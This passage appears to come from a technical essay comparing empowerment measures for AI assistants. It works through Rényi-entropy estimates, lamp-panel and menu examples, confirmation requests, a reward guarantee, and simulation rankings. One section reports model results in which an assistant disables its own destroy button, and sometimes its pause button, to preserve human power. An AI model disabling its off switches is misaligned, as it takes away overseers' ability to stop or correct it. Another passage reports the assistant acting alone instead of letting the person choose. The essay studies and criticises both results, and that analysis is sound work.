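Let Z be the sum of P₀(s)^(1/(1+β)) over all outcomes. The sum in the last expression equals ln Z minus the KL divergence of r from the distribution P₀(s)^(1/(1+β))/Z. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is

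F(β) = ((1+β)/β) · ln Σ P₀(s)^(1/(1+β)).

With α = 1/(1+β), the factor in front is 1/(1−α), and F(β) equals the Rényi entropy H_α(P₀). Shayevitz (2010), in *A Note on a Characterization of Rényi Measures*, proves this identity for any distribution and any order below 1, and notes that work on guessing problems had already used it.

As β increases from 0 to infinity, the order falls from 1 to 0. At β = 0, the estimate is the Shannon entropy of the outcomes that the default policy produces. The order is 1/2 at β = 1 and 1/4 at β = 3. As β approaches infinity, the estimate comes to depend only on the number of reachable outcomes. This limit equals standard empowerment if the default policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

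The formula also describes how the number of guesses grows in a guessing problem, a link that van Erven and Harremoës credit to Erdal Arikan in *Rényi Divergence and Majorization*. Suppose an onlooker knows a person's habits and tries to guess a long series of habitual outcomes, naming whole series from most to least likely. The average number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the series, at the rate F(1). More generally, the average of the number of guesses raised to the power β grows exponentially at the rate βF(β). Unlikely series take very many guesses, so they dominate this average when β is high, just as rare outcomes dominate the estimate.

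### Two panels

Panel X has eight lamps. By habit, the person lights the first lamp 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time. Panel Y has three lamps, which the person lights equally often.

At β = 0, panel X scores −0.93 log₂ 0.93 − 7 · 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 = 0.56 bits. At β = 1, it scores 2 log₂(√0.93 + 7√0.01) = 2 log₂ 1.664 = 1.47 bits, and as β goes to infinity, its score approaches log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Panel Y's outcomes are equally likely, so it scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, at every β.

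| β | Time spent on X's seven unusual lamps | Panel X (bits) | Panel Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 42% | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 69% | 2.23 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 82% | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| ∞ | 87.5% | 3.00 | 1.58 |

The crossing point is near β = 1.18. An assistant that assumes a lower β will give the person panel Y, and one that assumes a higher β will give them panel X.

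Panel X overtakes panel Y later partly because of the penalty for leaving the habit. At the crossing point, β = 1.18, the person on panel X transmits 2.30 bits, but the penalty subtracts 0.72, which leaves 1.58, the same as panel Y. If the estimate counted only the information, panel X would overtake at β = 0.53. Between 0.53 and 1.18, the ranking therefore depends on whether the penalty is counted, so designers have to decide whether the effort of breaking a habit is a real burden on the person or merely a device for predicting behaviour.

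Panel X gains from a rising β because it offers many outcomes that take unusual actions. How quickly such a state gains depends on both the rarity and the number of those outcomes. Suppose that habit produces one outcome with probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over m others. The formula for the best policy implies that the person divides their time equally between the usual outcome and the unusual ones when

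β = ln((1−ε)/ε) / ln m.

For panel X this is 1.33. If a thousand unusual outcomes shared a default probability of 1%, it would be 0.67, so having many unusual outcomes can more than make up for their rarity. With a single unusual outcome, ln m is zero and the person reaches an equal division only in the limit. This is why the state with one useful button among 101 gains so slowly. If a state's outcomes are all equally habitual, its estimate doesn't change, but other states overtake it.

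Ecologists know this kind of reversal well. *Entropy and Diversity* compares two bird communities, one with more species but a dominant one, and another with fewer species in balance. The first is more diverse at low orders and the second at high orders. *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) concludes that when two such curves cross, a ranking is meaningful only for a stated order. The order expresses how much an ecologist cares about rare species, so there may be no correct order. The β that an assistant uses, however, is supposed to describe a person, so observations of that person could in principle show which side of the crossing they are on.

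### Sensitivity to the default policy

The crossing point depends on the assumed habits, so a good estimate of β alone does not determine the ranking. In the following table, the default probability of each of panel X's seven unusual lamps varies, the first lamp gets the remaining probability, and panel Y stays the same.

| Default probability of each unusual lamp | Panel X at β = 0 (bits) | X overtakes Y at β of about |
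|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 1.64 | X leads throughout |

Raising the probabilities from 1% to 3% moves the crossing point from β = 1.18 to β = 0.22, which changes the panel the assistant provides to someone with a β of 0.6. At about 3.8%, the reversal disappears. Errors about rare outcomes affect the estimates most. At β = 1, a small change in the default probability of an unusual lamp moves panel X's estimate almost ten times as much as the same change to the first lamp.

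Many models avoid the question by assuming a uniform default. But when each action has its own certain outcome, a uniform default already achieves capacity, so the estimate doesn't depend on β. Panel X then scores 3 bits and panel Y 1.58 bits, however limited the person is assumed to be. The ranking of two deterministic states can reverse only if the person's habits are uneven or some actions duplicate one another.

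A designer could instead take the default from a record of what the person has done, but such records miss rare actions. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that at any order below 1, rare species dominate the Hill number once there are enough of them. Every β above zero corresponds to an order below 1, so enough rare outcomes likewise dominate the empowerment estimate. In the state where a thousand unusual outcomes share a default probability of 1%, the true estimate at β = 1 is 4.1 bits. A record of 100 habitual actions has a 37% chance of containing none of these outcomes, and a default taken directly from that record would give an estimate of zero at every β. The record is about equally likely to contain exactly one, which would give an estimate of 0.26 bits at β = 1. Almost three quarters of such records would therefore give an estimate below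 a tenth of the true figure.

Designers can fix this by giving every known action a minimum default probability. They must then choose the minimum, and for panel X, 1% and 3% give quite different answers.

### When a reversal must happen and when it cannot

In the easiest cases, the Shannon entropy of the default outcomes and the number of reachable outcomes are enough to tell whether the ranking of two deterministic states reverses. If one state has higher entropy and the other has more reachable outcomes, their estimates must cross at least once, because the estimates are continuous in β.

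Even if two states rank the same way at β = 0 and in the limit of large β, the ranking can reverse in between. Suppose that panel Z is panel Y with six extra lamps, each of which the person lights once in a million presses. Panel Z ranks above panel X at β = 0, by 1.58 bits to 0.56, and in the limit, by nine outcomes to eight. But panel X ranks higher when β is between about 1.2 and 43. At β = 10, for example, it leads by 2.73 bits to 2.36. A designer who checked only the two extremes would choose panel Z for everybody, including people in that middle range, for whom panel X is better.

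The number of crossings can be bounded by listing the default outcome probabilities of both states together, from largest to smallest, after removing in pairs any that the two states share. There are at most as many crossings as the number of times the list switches from one state to the other, minus one. This follows from Descartes' rule of signs, which also holds for sums of exponentials. One is subtracted because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, which makes the two sums equal at α = 1. For panels X and Y, the list has one probability from X (0.93), then three from Y, then seven from X. That makes two switches, so the crossing at 1.18 is the only one. The list for X and Z has three switches, and both possible crossings occur.

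*Entropy and Diversity* reports that curves from real ecological data typically cross at most once, although in principle the number of crossings has no upper bound. Using published data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, it finds that the curves cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. That count is based on orders from 0 to 2, whereas β covers only orders from 0 to 1, and there is no reason to expect buttons and habits to have the same statistics as marine organisms. Still, the count suggests that reversals can occur outside contrived examples.

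The ranking of some pairs of states cannot reverse at any β. This is the case when the default outcomes of one state majorise those of the other. With the probabilities of each distribution sorted from largest to smallest, P majorises Q if the largest probability of P is at least as large as that of Q, the sum of the two largest is at least as large, and so on down the list. *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty* (2020) explains that Q is then more disordered, or more spread out, than P. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (2018) notes that the more spread-out distribution never has the lower Rényi entropy, for any positive order. The state whose default outcomes are majorised therefore scores at least as high as the other at every β.

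According to *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (2013), the ordering is strict at positive orders unless the two sorted lists are identical, but it allows ties at order 0. In Panel X, the version with unusual lamps at 1% majorises the version at 3%, so the 3% version ranks higher at every finite β, and the two tie at 3 bits in the limit of infinite β.

*Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (2026) points out that merging outcomes of any distribution always produces one that majorises the original. If an assistant rewires a panel so that two lamps become one, the merged panel therefore majorises the original, whatever the person's habits were. An assistant choosing only between a panel and a coarser version of it can ignore both β and the default policy. The choice is harder when the panels offer different things.

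Panels X and Y fail the majorisation test in both directions. The largest probability is 0.93 for X and 0.33 for Y, but the three largest add up to 0.95 for X and 1 for Y. Failing the test does not guarantee a reversal. With the unusual lamps at 4%, the panels still fail it, but X ranks higher at every β from zero upwards. *Inequalities that Collectively Completely Characterize the Catalytic Majorization Relation* (2007) shows that the exact condition for one distribution to rank above another at all orders, including negative ones, is catalytic majorisation. This requires majorisation to hold after combining both distributions with some third, independent distribution. For panels, this amounts to giving the person the same additional panel in both states. Even this condition is stricter than necessary here, because values of β between zero and infinity only involve orders between 0 and 1.

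### Noisy buttons

The identity fails when the outcomes are noisy, because some of their variety no longer comes from the person. For example, two buttons might each light their own lamp 80% of the time and the other's 20%. If the person presses them equally often by habit, both lamps are equally likely, and the entropy of the outcomes is 0.693 nats, as it would be with reliable buttons. But noise accounts for 0.500 nats of this, which leaves 0.193 nats. Pressing the buttons equally often already achieves the capacity of this pair, so the estimate is 0.193 nats at every β.

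Reversals still happen. The state with one useful button among 101 ranks below the noisy pair at low β, because two unreliable buttons that the person uses are worth more than a reliable one that they rarely press. It overtakes the noisy pair near β = 1.1.

In noisy states, the end points to compare are the mutual information under the default policy and the channel capacity. If two states rank in opposite orders at these end points, their ranking must again reverse somewhere in between. Majorisation of the default outcomes no longer rules out a reversal. However, the ranking cannot reverse if both states have the same actions and default policy, and the second state's outcomes are the first's with extra noise. By the data-processing inequality, every policy then transmits at most as much information in the second state as in the first, at the same penalty, so the second state cannot rank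 higher at any β.

For less symmetrical noise, F generally has to come from the adapted Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. A formula that follows from one of Shayevitz's results provides an upper bound without any iteration:

F(β) ≤ ((1+β)/β) · ln Σ_s [ Σ_a π₀(a) P(s|a)^(1+β) ]^(1/(1+β)).

The two sides are equal when there is no noise. With noise, the bound can be loose. For the pair of unreliable buttons at β = 1, it is 0.31 nats, while the true value is 0.193. The bound is most useful when one state's value exceeds the other's upper bound, which settles their order at that β. As β grows, the bound approaches log Σ_s max_a P(s|a), provided the default includes every action. This limit is the individual power that Heitzig and Potham obtain for a fully rational person when each single outcome counts as a goal and ζ is 1.

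### A hard ceiling

A simpler way to model a limited person is to assume they can use at most c bits of influence, and to score each state by the smaller of c and its standard empowerment. This ceiling can never reverse a ranking, because the state with higher standard empowerment either stays ahead or ties. With a ceiling of 2 bits, panel X scores 2 and panel Y scores 1.58. With a ceiling of 1 bit, both score 1. Panel X never ranks below panel Y, even for someone whose habits make panel Y the better choice.

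Ruiz-Serra and colleagues supply a natural value for the ceiling, since a person who pursues one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of the channel, however large its capacity. In their example, an assistant can either let the person flip seven switches that have nothing to do with any of their four goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach the goals. Over three steps, the capacity is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with the goals, so capacity alone wrongly ranks the switches higher. A ceiling of log₂ 4 = 2 bits only turns this into a tie, even though the person can reach all four goals when the switches are frozen and none otherwise.

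*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) applies a hard limit on departures from habit to reward-maximising agents. This kind of limit behaves differently from a hard limit on influence. Suppose that the person with the two panels maximises influence under a fixed bound on KL divergence from the default. With a bound of zero, they transmit 0.56 bits on panel X and 1.58 bits on panel Y. As the bound loosens, they can use X's unusual lamps more often, and panel X catches up at about 0.18 nats and leads at looser bounds.

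## Analyses of model assistants: menus, confirmations and guarantees

The ranking of two states can reverse as β rises, but this matters in practice only if it changes what an assistant does. In a few small model situations, a formula containing β gives the assistant's best action. Heitzig and Potham derive such formulas for an assistant that tries to raise a person's individual power, a measure that depends on β but differs from both the penalised-capacity and the goal-driven estimates.

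### Individual power

Individual power starts from the chance that a person attains each goal they might have. Let C_g(s) be the person's capability to attain goal g from state s. It is 1 if s already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is the average of C_g over the states that may come next, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that later success counts for less. In a one-step problem without discounting, C_g is the probability of success. Individual power is then

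I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms. Delaying every goal equally multiplies every C_g by the same factor. If this must never change the ranking of two states, the formula has to raise each C_g to a fixed exponent ζ. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power over two unrelated matters add up. The exponent has to exceed 1 so that reliability counts. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, offers four goals that the person can attain half the time. With ζ = 1 this choice would also be worth 1 bit, but with ζ = 2 it is worth 0 bits.

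They argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. If k outcomes each occur with probability 1/k whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is the negative of the log₂ k for full control only when ζ is 2. The argument is elegant but not very convincing, and the menus below show how much depends on the choice of ζ.

Unlike the penalised-capacity estimate, individual power needs a list of goals and does not subtract a penalty for leaving a habit. The goal-driven estimate uses the same list and the same model of the person, but it measures how clearly the outcome reveals the goal, whereas individual power measures how often the person attains it. In the library and café example, the goal-driven estimate falls to zero as β rises from 5 to infinity, while individual power with ζ = 2 rises from 0.38 to 0.44 bits.

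In a one-step problem, individual power never falls as β rises, but the ranking of two states can still reverse, even twice. Panels X and Y show this when each lamp is a possible goal and ζ = 2. At β = 0, panel X scores −0.21 bits and panel Y scores −1.58. At β = 2, panel Y is ahead, with 0.89 bits to panel X's 0.02. As β grows without limit, panel X leads again, with 3 bits to panel Y's 1.58. The ranking reverses near β = 0.94 and β = 4.7. Panel X leads at low β because habit alone lights its first lamp 93% of the time, so a person who wants that lamp nearly always gets it, and squaring the probabilities gives one near-certain success more weight than three mediocre ones. The penalised-capacity estimate ranks panel Y higher at β = 0 because it increases with the variety of outcomes that habit produces.

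Heitzig and Potham's full objective also combines power across people and over time. If there is only one person and the assistant looks no further than the state its action leads to, the objective ranks actions by individual power alone. The assistant then takes the top-ranked action most often, but not always. How often depends on the assistant's own inverse temperature, which is separate from the person's β.

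### How many options to offer

Suppose an assistant decides how many options to show a person, where each option reliably produces its own outcome and each outcome is a possible goal. Standard empowerment is always higher for the longer menu. If the default policy is uniform, so is the penalised-capacity estimate, whatever β is.

A free-energy person gives the option they want a weight of e^β and every other option a weight of 1. They therefore choose correctly with probability

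p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

This is the same for all k goals, so individual power is log₂(k·p^ζ). A longer menu raises k but lowers p. Setting the derivative of ln k − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1) to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

This is the formula that Heitzig and Potham report. The goal-driven estimate has an optimum too. With k equally likely goals, all outcomes are equally likely overall, so the information is ln k minus the entropy of the person's choice once the goal is fixed. Writing D for e^β + k − 1, that entropy is ln D − βe^β/D, which gives

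I(G;S′) = ln k − ln D + βe^β/D nats.

At the maximum, 1/k − 1/D − βe^β/D² = 0. Multiplying by kD², and using D − k = e^β − 1, turns this into D(e^β − 1) = kβe^β. Solving for k gives

k* = (e^β − 1)² / (βe^β − e^β + 1).

The table gives the best whole number of options under each measure, with ζ = 2 for individual power.

| β | Best menu, individual power | Success rate on it | Best menu, goal-driven estimate | Success rate on it |
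|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 3 | 58% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 5 | 65% |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 9 | 72% |
| 4 | 54 | 51% | 17 | 77% |
| 5 | 147 | 50% | 37 | 80% |

Under both measures, the optimal menu is longer for more rational people, but the two optimal lengths soon diverge. With ζ = 2, maximizing individual power means adding options until the person gets what they want only about half the time. The goal-driven estimate peaks at a shorter menu, because a wrong choice also makes the outcome a misleading sign of the goal. The two optima coincide when ζ = β/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.3 at β = 2 and 5.0 at β = 5. In effect, the goal-driven estimate gives more weight to reliability as the person becomes more rational.

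An assistant that has to choose between a menu of five and a menu of twenty faces a plain reversal.

| β | Goal-driven, 5 options (bits) | Goal-driven, 20 options (bits) | Individual power, 5 options (bits) | Individual power, 20 options (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −1.67 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 2.40 | 2.12 | 3.46 |
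| ∞ | 2.32 | 4.32 | 2.32 | 4.32 |

Under the goal-driven estimate, menus of five and twenty options score equally at a β between 3.1 and 3.2. Under individual power with ζ = 2, menus of m and n options score equally when e^β − 1 = √(mn), which for five and twenty options gives β = ln 11, or about 2.4. A person with a β of 3 would therefore get five options under the goal-driven estimate and twenty under individual power. An assistant that maximised standard empowerment would offer everybody twenty options.

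More troublingly, with the shortest menus the assistant may take the decision away from the person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the same work, considers an assistant that can carry out one of two tasks on its own initiative or commit to a labelled button for each. Acting alone gives the person one certain outcome, which scores 0 bits. If the person will press one of the two buttons, committing to them scores higher only when 2p^ζ exceeds 1, where p is the probability that the person presses the right one. With ζ = 2, p must be at least 71%, which requires a β above 0.88. Below that, the assistant acts alone. It would never do this under the goal-driven estimate, because one option always scores zero and two options score more than zero at any positive β.

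One menu may also have to serve several people. To combine their scores, Heitzig and Potham minimize the sum of 2^(−ξI) over the people, where ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with β = 2 would get 6 options alone, and a person with β = 4 would get 54. Together they get 10, which is much closer to what suits the less rational person. This follows from the decision to protect whoever has least power, though someone who prefers long menus might resent it.

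### Where the penalty on long menus comes from

In the model, people succeed less often with long menus because the uniform default spreads over every option, so each added option is another they might choose by mistake. At β = 2, the right option on a menu of twenty has a weight of 7.4 and the nineteen wrong ones have a combined weight of 19, so the person succeeds 28% of the time. On a menu of five, they succeed 65% of the time. The model doesn't describe fatigue, confusion or regret, which people associate with having too much choice.

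The penalty disappears if the person can ignore the extra options. If they only ever want one of five familiar items, and their default gives the other fifteen zero probability, they succeed 65% of the time on either menu. The menus then score equally on both measures, and β no longer affects the comparison. If the default gives the extra items 5% in total, the success rate falls only to 63%. An assistant that assumes a uniform default will therefore shorten menus even for people who would have ignored the extra items. Experiments on choice overload, rather than the formula, would have to show whether long menus really make people choose worse.

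The layout of the menu also affects both estimates, even when β stays the same. Suppose the assistant sorts the twenty options into four groups of five, and the person picks a group and then an item, with β = 2 at both steps. The value of the right group is the 65% chance of then picking the right item. This gives a 55% chance of choosing the right group and a 36% chance of success overall, up from 28% without groups. Individual power rises from 0.65 to 1.35 bits, which puts the sorted menu above the menu of five (1.07 bits). The goal-driven estimate rises from 0.41 to 0.67 bits, just short of the menu of five.

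The kind of mistake a person makes matters most. Heitzig and Potham sometimes assume that a person errs with a fixed probability ε instead of following a free-energy policy. If ε doesn't depend on the length of the menu, individual power is log₂ k + ζ log₂(1 − ε), so a longer menu gives more power however large ε is. An optimal menu size exists only if mistakes become more frequent as options are added. The more detailed model of behaviour they outline combines the two ideas. The person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise follows a softmax policy, which is a free-energy policy with a uniform default. If someone acts from a uniform habit half the time and chooses perfectly otherwise, individual power with ζ = 2 rises with every added option, so a single β cannot represent both habit and imprecise choice.

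In the same outline, β may vary from one situation to another. The assistant would then have a reason to steer people into situations where they choose more carefully. It could do this by giving them clearer labels and more time, or by keeping them away from whatever they are bad at according to its model.

### Asking for confirmation

People can also give mistaken orders, so an assistant has to decide how many times to ask before it obeys. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits in advance to act once it has received the same order k times in a row, counting the first. If the answers differ, the process starts again. Each answer takes one time step.

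The k answers are all correct with probability (1 − ε)^k and all wrong with probability ε^k. Let q be the remaining probability, that of starting again. The person's capability to attain the goal satisfies C = γ^k[(1 − ε)^k + qC], so

C = γ^k(1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q).

Both goals have the same C, so the best k is the one that maximises C, whatever the value of ζ. The table gives C for a discount factor of 0.99.

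| Error rate ε | One order | Two orders | Three orders | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.9796 | 0.9694 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8910 | 0.9639 | 0.9584 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6930 | 0.8163 | 0.8562 | 3 |
| 0.48 | 0.5148 | 0.5189 | 0.4989 | 2 |

Requiring three orders is better than requiring two only when the error rate ε is between about 0.13 and 0.45. A person who is nearly always right gains too little from being asked again to justify the delay. With moderate error rates, confirmation filters out most mistakes. When answers are close to random, three matching answers take a long time to arrive and are nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Above an error rate of about 0.484, a single order is best again. For discount factors near 1, Heitzig and Potham give the approximation k ≈ ln(1 − γ)/ln ε. It matches the table for ε = 0.01 and 0.1, but at ε = 0.48 it gives six orders when the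 best number is two.

The best number of orders is finite only because of discounting. Without it, C would be (1 − ε)^k / ((1 − ε)^k + ε^k), which increases with every extra confirmation for any error rate between 0 and one half. The best number also depends on how the discounting is done. The 2025 version left the first round undiscounted, and for ε = 0.1 its best number was three orders instead of two. An assistant that maximises standard empowerment has no reason to ask for confirmation, because it assumes that the person never gives an order by mistake.

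If each answer is treated as a separate choice in which the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the error rate is 1/(1 + e^β). Error rates of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.48 then correspond to β of about 4.6, 2.2, 0.85 and 0.08. Under this assumption, the assistant asks people most often when their β is between about 0.2 and 1.9.

A free-energy person with a fixed β makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Asking for confirmation lowers the stakes of each answer, because wrongly saying no only causes a delay of a few steps. At β = 2.2, a person who must give two matching orders gets the first one wrong 38% of the time and fails to confirm a correct order 41% of the time. Their capability is 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a single order. A single order also gives higher capability at the other three values of β. The case for confirmation therefore depends on people answering a routine question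 about as reliably as a decisive one. That seems to describe most people better than the alternative, but the reversals in the table come from a model with a fixed error rate and may vanish in one with a fixed β.

### Pausing and destroying the assistant

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether an assistant would leave its own off switches enabled. In their model, the assistant can enable a pause button, or both a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives the person more options, but while the assistant is off, the person has less power over everything else. The assistant usually disables the destroy button, because that loss would be permanent, and enables the pause button unless it expects the person to press it too often. In a numerical example, the person's power falls from 100 to 90 without the assistant's help, and the discount factor is 0.99. The assistant then enables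 the pause button only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven time steps.

These results have no crossing point in β, because the model sets the probability of pressing each button directly, whatever the person's goals, so the person's rationality doesn't affect them. The 2025 version makes a similar assumption about a pill that would put the person in a permanent coma, and finds that a far-sighted assistant would hand it over only if the chance of their taking it were below roughly one in a million. To account for β in either case, a designer would first need a model of how often people with a given β press such buttons or take such pills by accident. The direction of the effect would then be fairly clear, at least for the pause button, since the assistant has more reason to disable the button when it expects more accidental presses. This is an uncomfortable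 property in a safety mechanism, because people may need the button most when the assistant's model of them is wrong.

### A guarantee about reward

Each of these cases concerns one decision. A general theorem linking empowerment to what people want would be more useful. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) prove what they describe as the first. Their assistant maximises a long-term version of effective empowerment, 𝓔, which is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later, summed over time with a discount factor γ. When γ is close to 1, the assistant gives more weight to the distant future.

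The theorem assumes that the person follows a softmax policy with inverse temperature β, in pursuit of a reward function drawn at random. The draw treats all states alike, so no state is more desirable than another on average. Every state must also be reachable. Let J be the person's average total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then for any β above zero and a sufficiently large γ,

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e)·J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β)·√𝓔.

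Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under the person's average reward, even though the assistant knows nothing about what they want.

β enters through a lemma about softmax choices. If k options have values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the person's choice is at least ln k − (β/e)². In other words, a person with a low β stays close to uniform choice, and so their actions can't reveal much about the reward they are pursuing. The proof takes as its extreme case one option worth 1 and the rest worth 0. The gap between ln k and the entropy is then exactly the goal-driven estimate for a menu of k reliable options. At β = 1, for instance, the lemma limits that estimate to 0.135 nats, and the best menu, with three options, reaches 0.123.

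A slightly tighter limit holds for any default policy. As β rises, the KL divergence from the default grows at a rate of β times the variance of the person's utility, which is at most 1/4 because utility lies between 0 and 1. The goal-driven estimate of any one-step state is therefore at most β²/8 nats. When β is 0.5, this limit is about 0.03 nats, however well the assistant arranges the options. Near β = 0, the assistant may still be able to reverse a ranking, but it can raise or lower the estimate only very slightly.

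The guarantee does not improve as β falls, even though the factor e/β grows. One reason is that behaviour at β = 0 does not depend on the reward. Since the prior treats all states alike, such behaviour earns the same average reward wherever it leads, and nothing the assistant does can change J. The other reason is that effective empowerment does not fall to zero with β. A person who presses one of two reliable buttons at random still transmits ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in a single press. For that press at β = 1, the square of the theorem's right-hand side would be at most 0.14 nats, so the inequality fails.

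The requirement of a large γ rules such cases out. If the influence of each action fades with time, accidental influence matters very little to an assistant that looks far enough ahead. The γ required depends on β. If the person presses one of the two buttons at every step, each press sets the lamp for the next step, and γ is 0.99, then effective empowerment is about 0.005 nats and the average reward is about one half, so the inequality holds only for β above roughly 0.38. With γ = 0.999, it holds down to about 0.12. The required γ approaches 1 as β approaches zero, so at any fixed γ the guarantee fails when β is small enough.

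β is also on a different scale here. Because J measures the total reward on a scale from 0 to 1, a single press in this example affects at most 1% of it. Someone with a β of 3 would choose the lamp they prefer at odds of at most 1.03 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 in a one-step choice between success and failure. A person to whom the theorem assigns a moderate β may be acting almost at random from moment to moment, although the odds of choosing the preferred option are higher when choices have lasting effects.

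Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't rule out reversals, because it gives only a lower bound on reward, and an action can raise that bound while lowering the reward itself. The menu example illustrates this risk, although a one-step choice lies outside the theorem's conditions. When all goals are equally likely, the person chooses each option equally often on average, so the effective empowerment of a menu with k options is log₂ k at every β, the same as its standard empowerment. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would offer twenty options instead of five, and a person with a β of 2 would then succeed 28% of the time instead of 65%.

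The estimate also depends on whose behaviour goes into the calculation. If the assistant watches someone pursue one fixed goal, and each action has a predictable outcome, the mutual information equals the entropy of that person's choices. It is highest when they choose at random and falls to zero when they choose perfectly. An assistant that relied on this figure would conclude that people lose influence as they become more skilled. Myers and colleagues avoid the problem in the theorem by averaging over many reward functions, but an assistant in use may have only one person to observe. The researchers tested their method with simulated partners, in gridworlds and a cooking game, and list the lack of tests with real people as one of its limitations.

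In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether empowerment is linked to reward. They estimated the effective empowerment of language models acting as agents in text games, on websites and with software tools, and found that it correlated strongly with average task performance. This supports the link for agents that are pursuing tasks competently. It is weaker evidence about an assistant's choices, because the study compared agents and settings of varying difficulty. Even with a strong correlation across those, the more empowering of two particular actions can earn less reward.

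*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports a test of the same objective with 18 programmers, who compared an assistant trained to complete only predictable code with a strong alternative. They preferred the first assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer. The training method has no β, but the designers still choose how much to leave to the programmer, because they set a threshold for how predictable code must be for the assistant to complete it. Since that threshold depends on the text, a novice and an expert who had written the same lines would get the same assistant.

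## Simulations: how often the measures disagree about the best state

The reversals so far come from panels and menus chosen to produce them. They show that the assumed β can change what an assistant does, but not how often it would. A simulation could estimate the frequency by generating many states at random, scoring each one at several values of β and counting how often their order changes. The simulations below are only partial evidence about reversals because they don't vary β in this way. They compare different measures for a perfectly rational person, limit the person in some other way, or keep the person's behaviour fixed.

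### What a sensitivity analysis should report

Kendall's τ (tau) is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It compares them one pair of states at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same state ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With n states there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n−1)/2).

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and opposite rankings have a τ of −1. If there are no ties, the share of discordant pairs, which the two rankings order differently, is (1 − τ)/2. This is one pair in ten when τ is 0.8.

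An assistant chooses the top-ranked state, however, and τ gives that state no special weight. A sensitivity analysis should also report how often two rankings put the same state first, and how much the person loses when they don't. The loss is the best state's score minus the chosen state's score, both computed at the person's actual β.

These numbers can rank states differently. One example applies the penalised-capacity estimate to five states from earlier sections: panels X, Y and Z, the reliable four-button panel whose user presses the first button 70% of the time, and the state with one useful button among 101. An assistant that assumes the user is a perfect optimiser chooses panel Z, which has the most lamps.

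| Person's β | Best state | τ with the ranking at infinite β | Loss from choosing panel Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Panel Z | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | Four-button panel | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Panel X | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Panel X | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| ∞ | Panel Z | 1 | 0 |

At β = 0 the assistant puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order, but the person loses nothing from its choice (panel Z leads panel Y by only 0.0001 bits). At β = 10 it gets only one pair wrong, but that pair is the top two, so the person loses 0.37 bits. Underestimating someone can cause a larger loss. An assistant that assumed β = 1 would give a perfect optimiser the four-button panel, which gives them 1.17 bits less than panel Z.

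### A thousand random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared rankings of this kind in 1,000 simulated environments, each containing 50 states. Each state is a table that gives the probability of each of five outcomes for each of eight actions. They drew every action's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities, with its parameter α set to 1. At this setting, all sets of five probabilities that add up to 1 are equally likely. A lower α makes actions more predictable because one outcome tends to dominate, while a higher α makes them less predictable by pulling all five probabilities towards 20%.

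Each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the person's goal. The simulated person takes one action, always the one most likely to produce the outcome they want, which makes them a free-energy person at infinite β. For every state, the researchers calculated standard empowerment, the goal-driven estimate, and the floor under that estimate given by individual power with ζ = 1. In this set-up, the floor ranks states in the same order as the person's average success rate.

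Standard empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and the goal-driven estimate averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% as much. Five outcomes could carry up to 2.32 bits, so these states are very noisy. Even with perfect choices, the person attains a goal only about 47% of the time. On average, noise prevents 1.69 bits of goal information from reaching the outcome, and goal aliasing prevents another 0.14 bits. Aliasing occurs in a third of the states.

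| Rankings compared | Mean τ | Pairs in opposite order | Same state on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard empowerment and goal-driven estimate | 0.751 | 12% | 57.8% |
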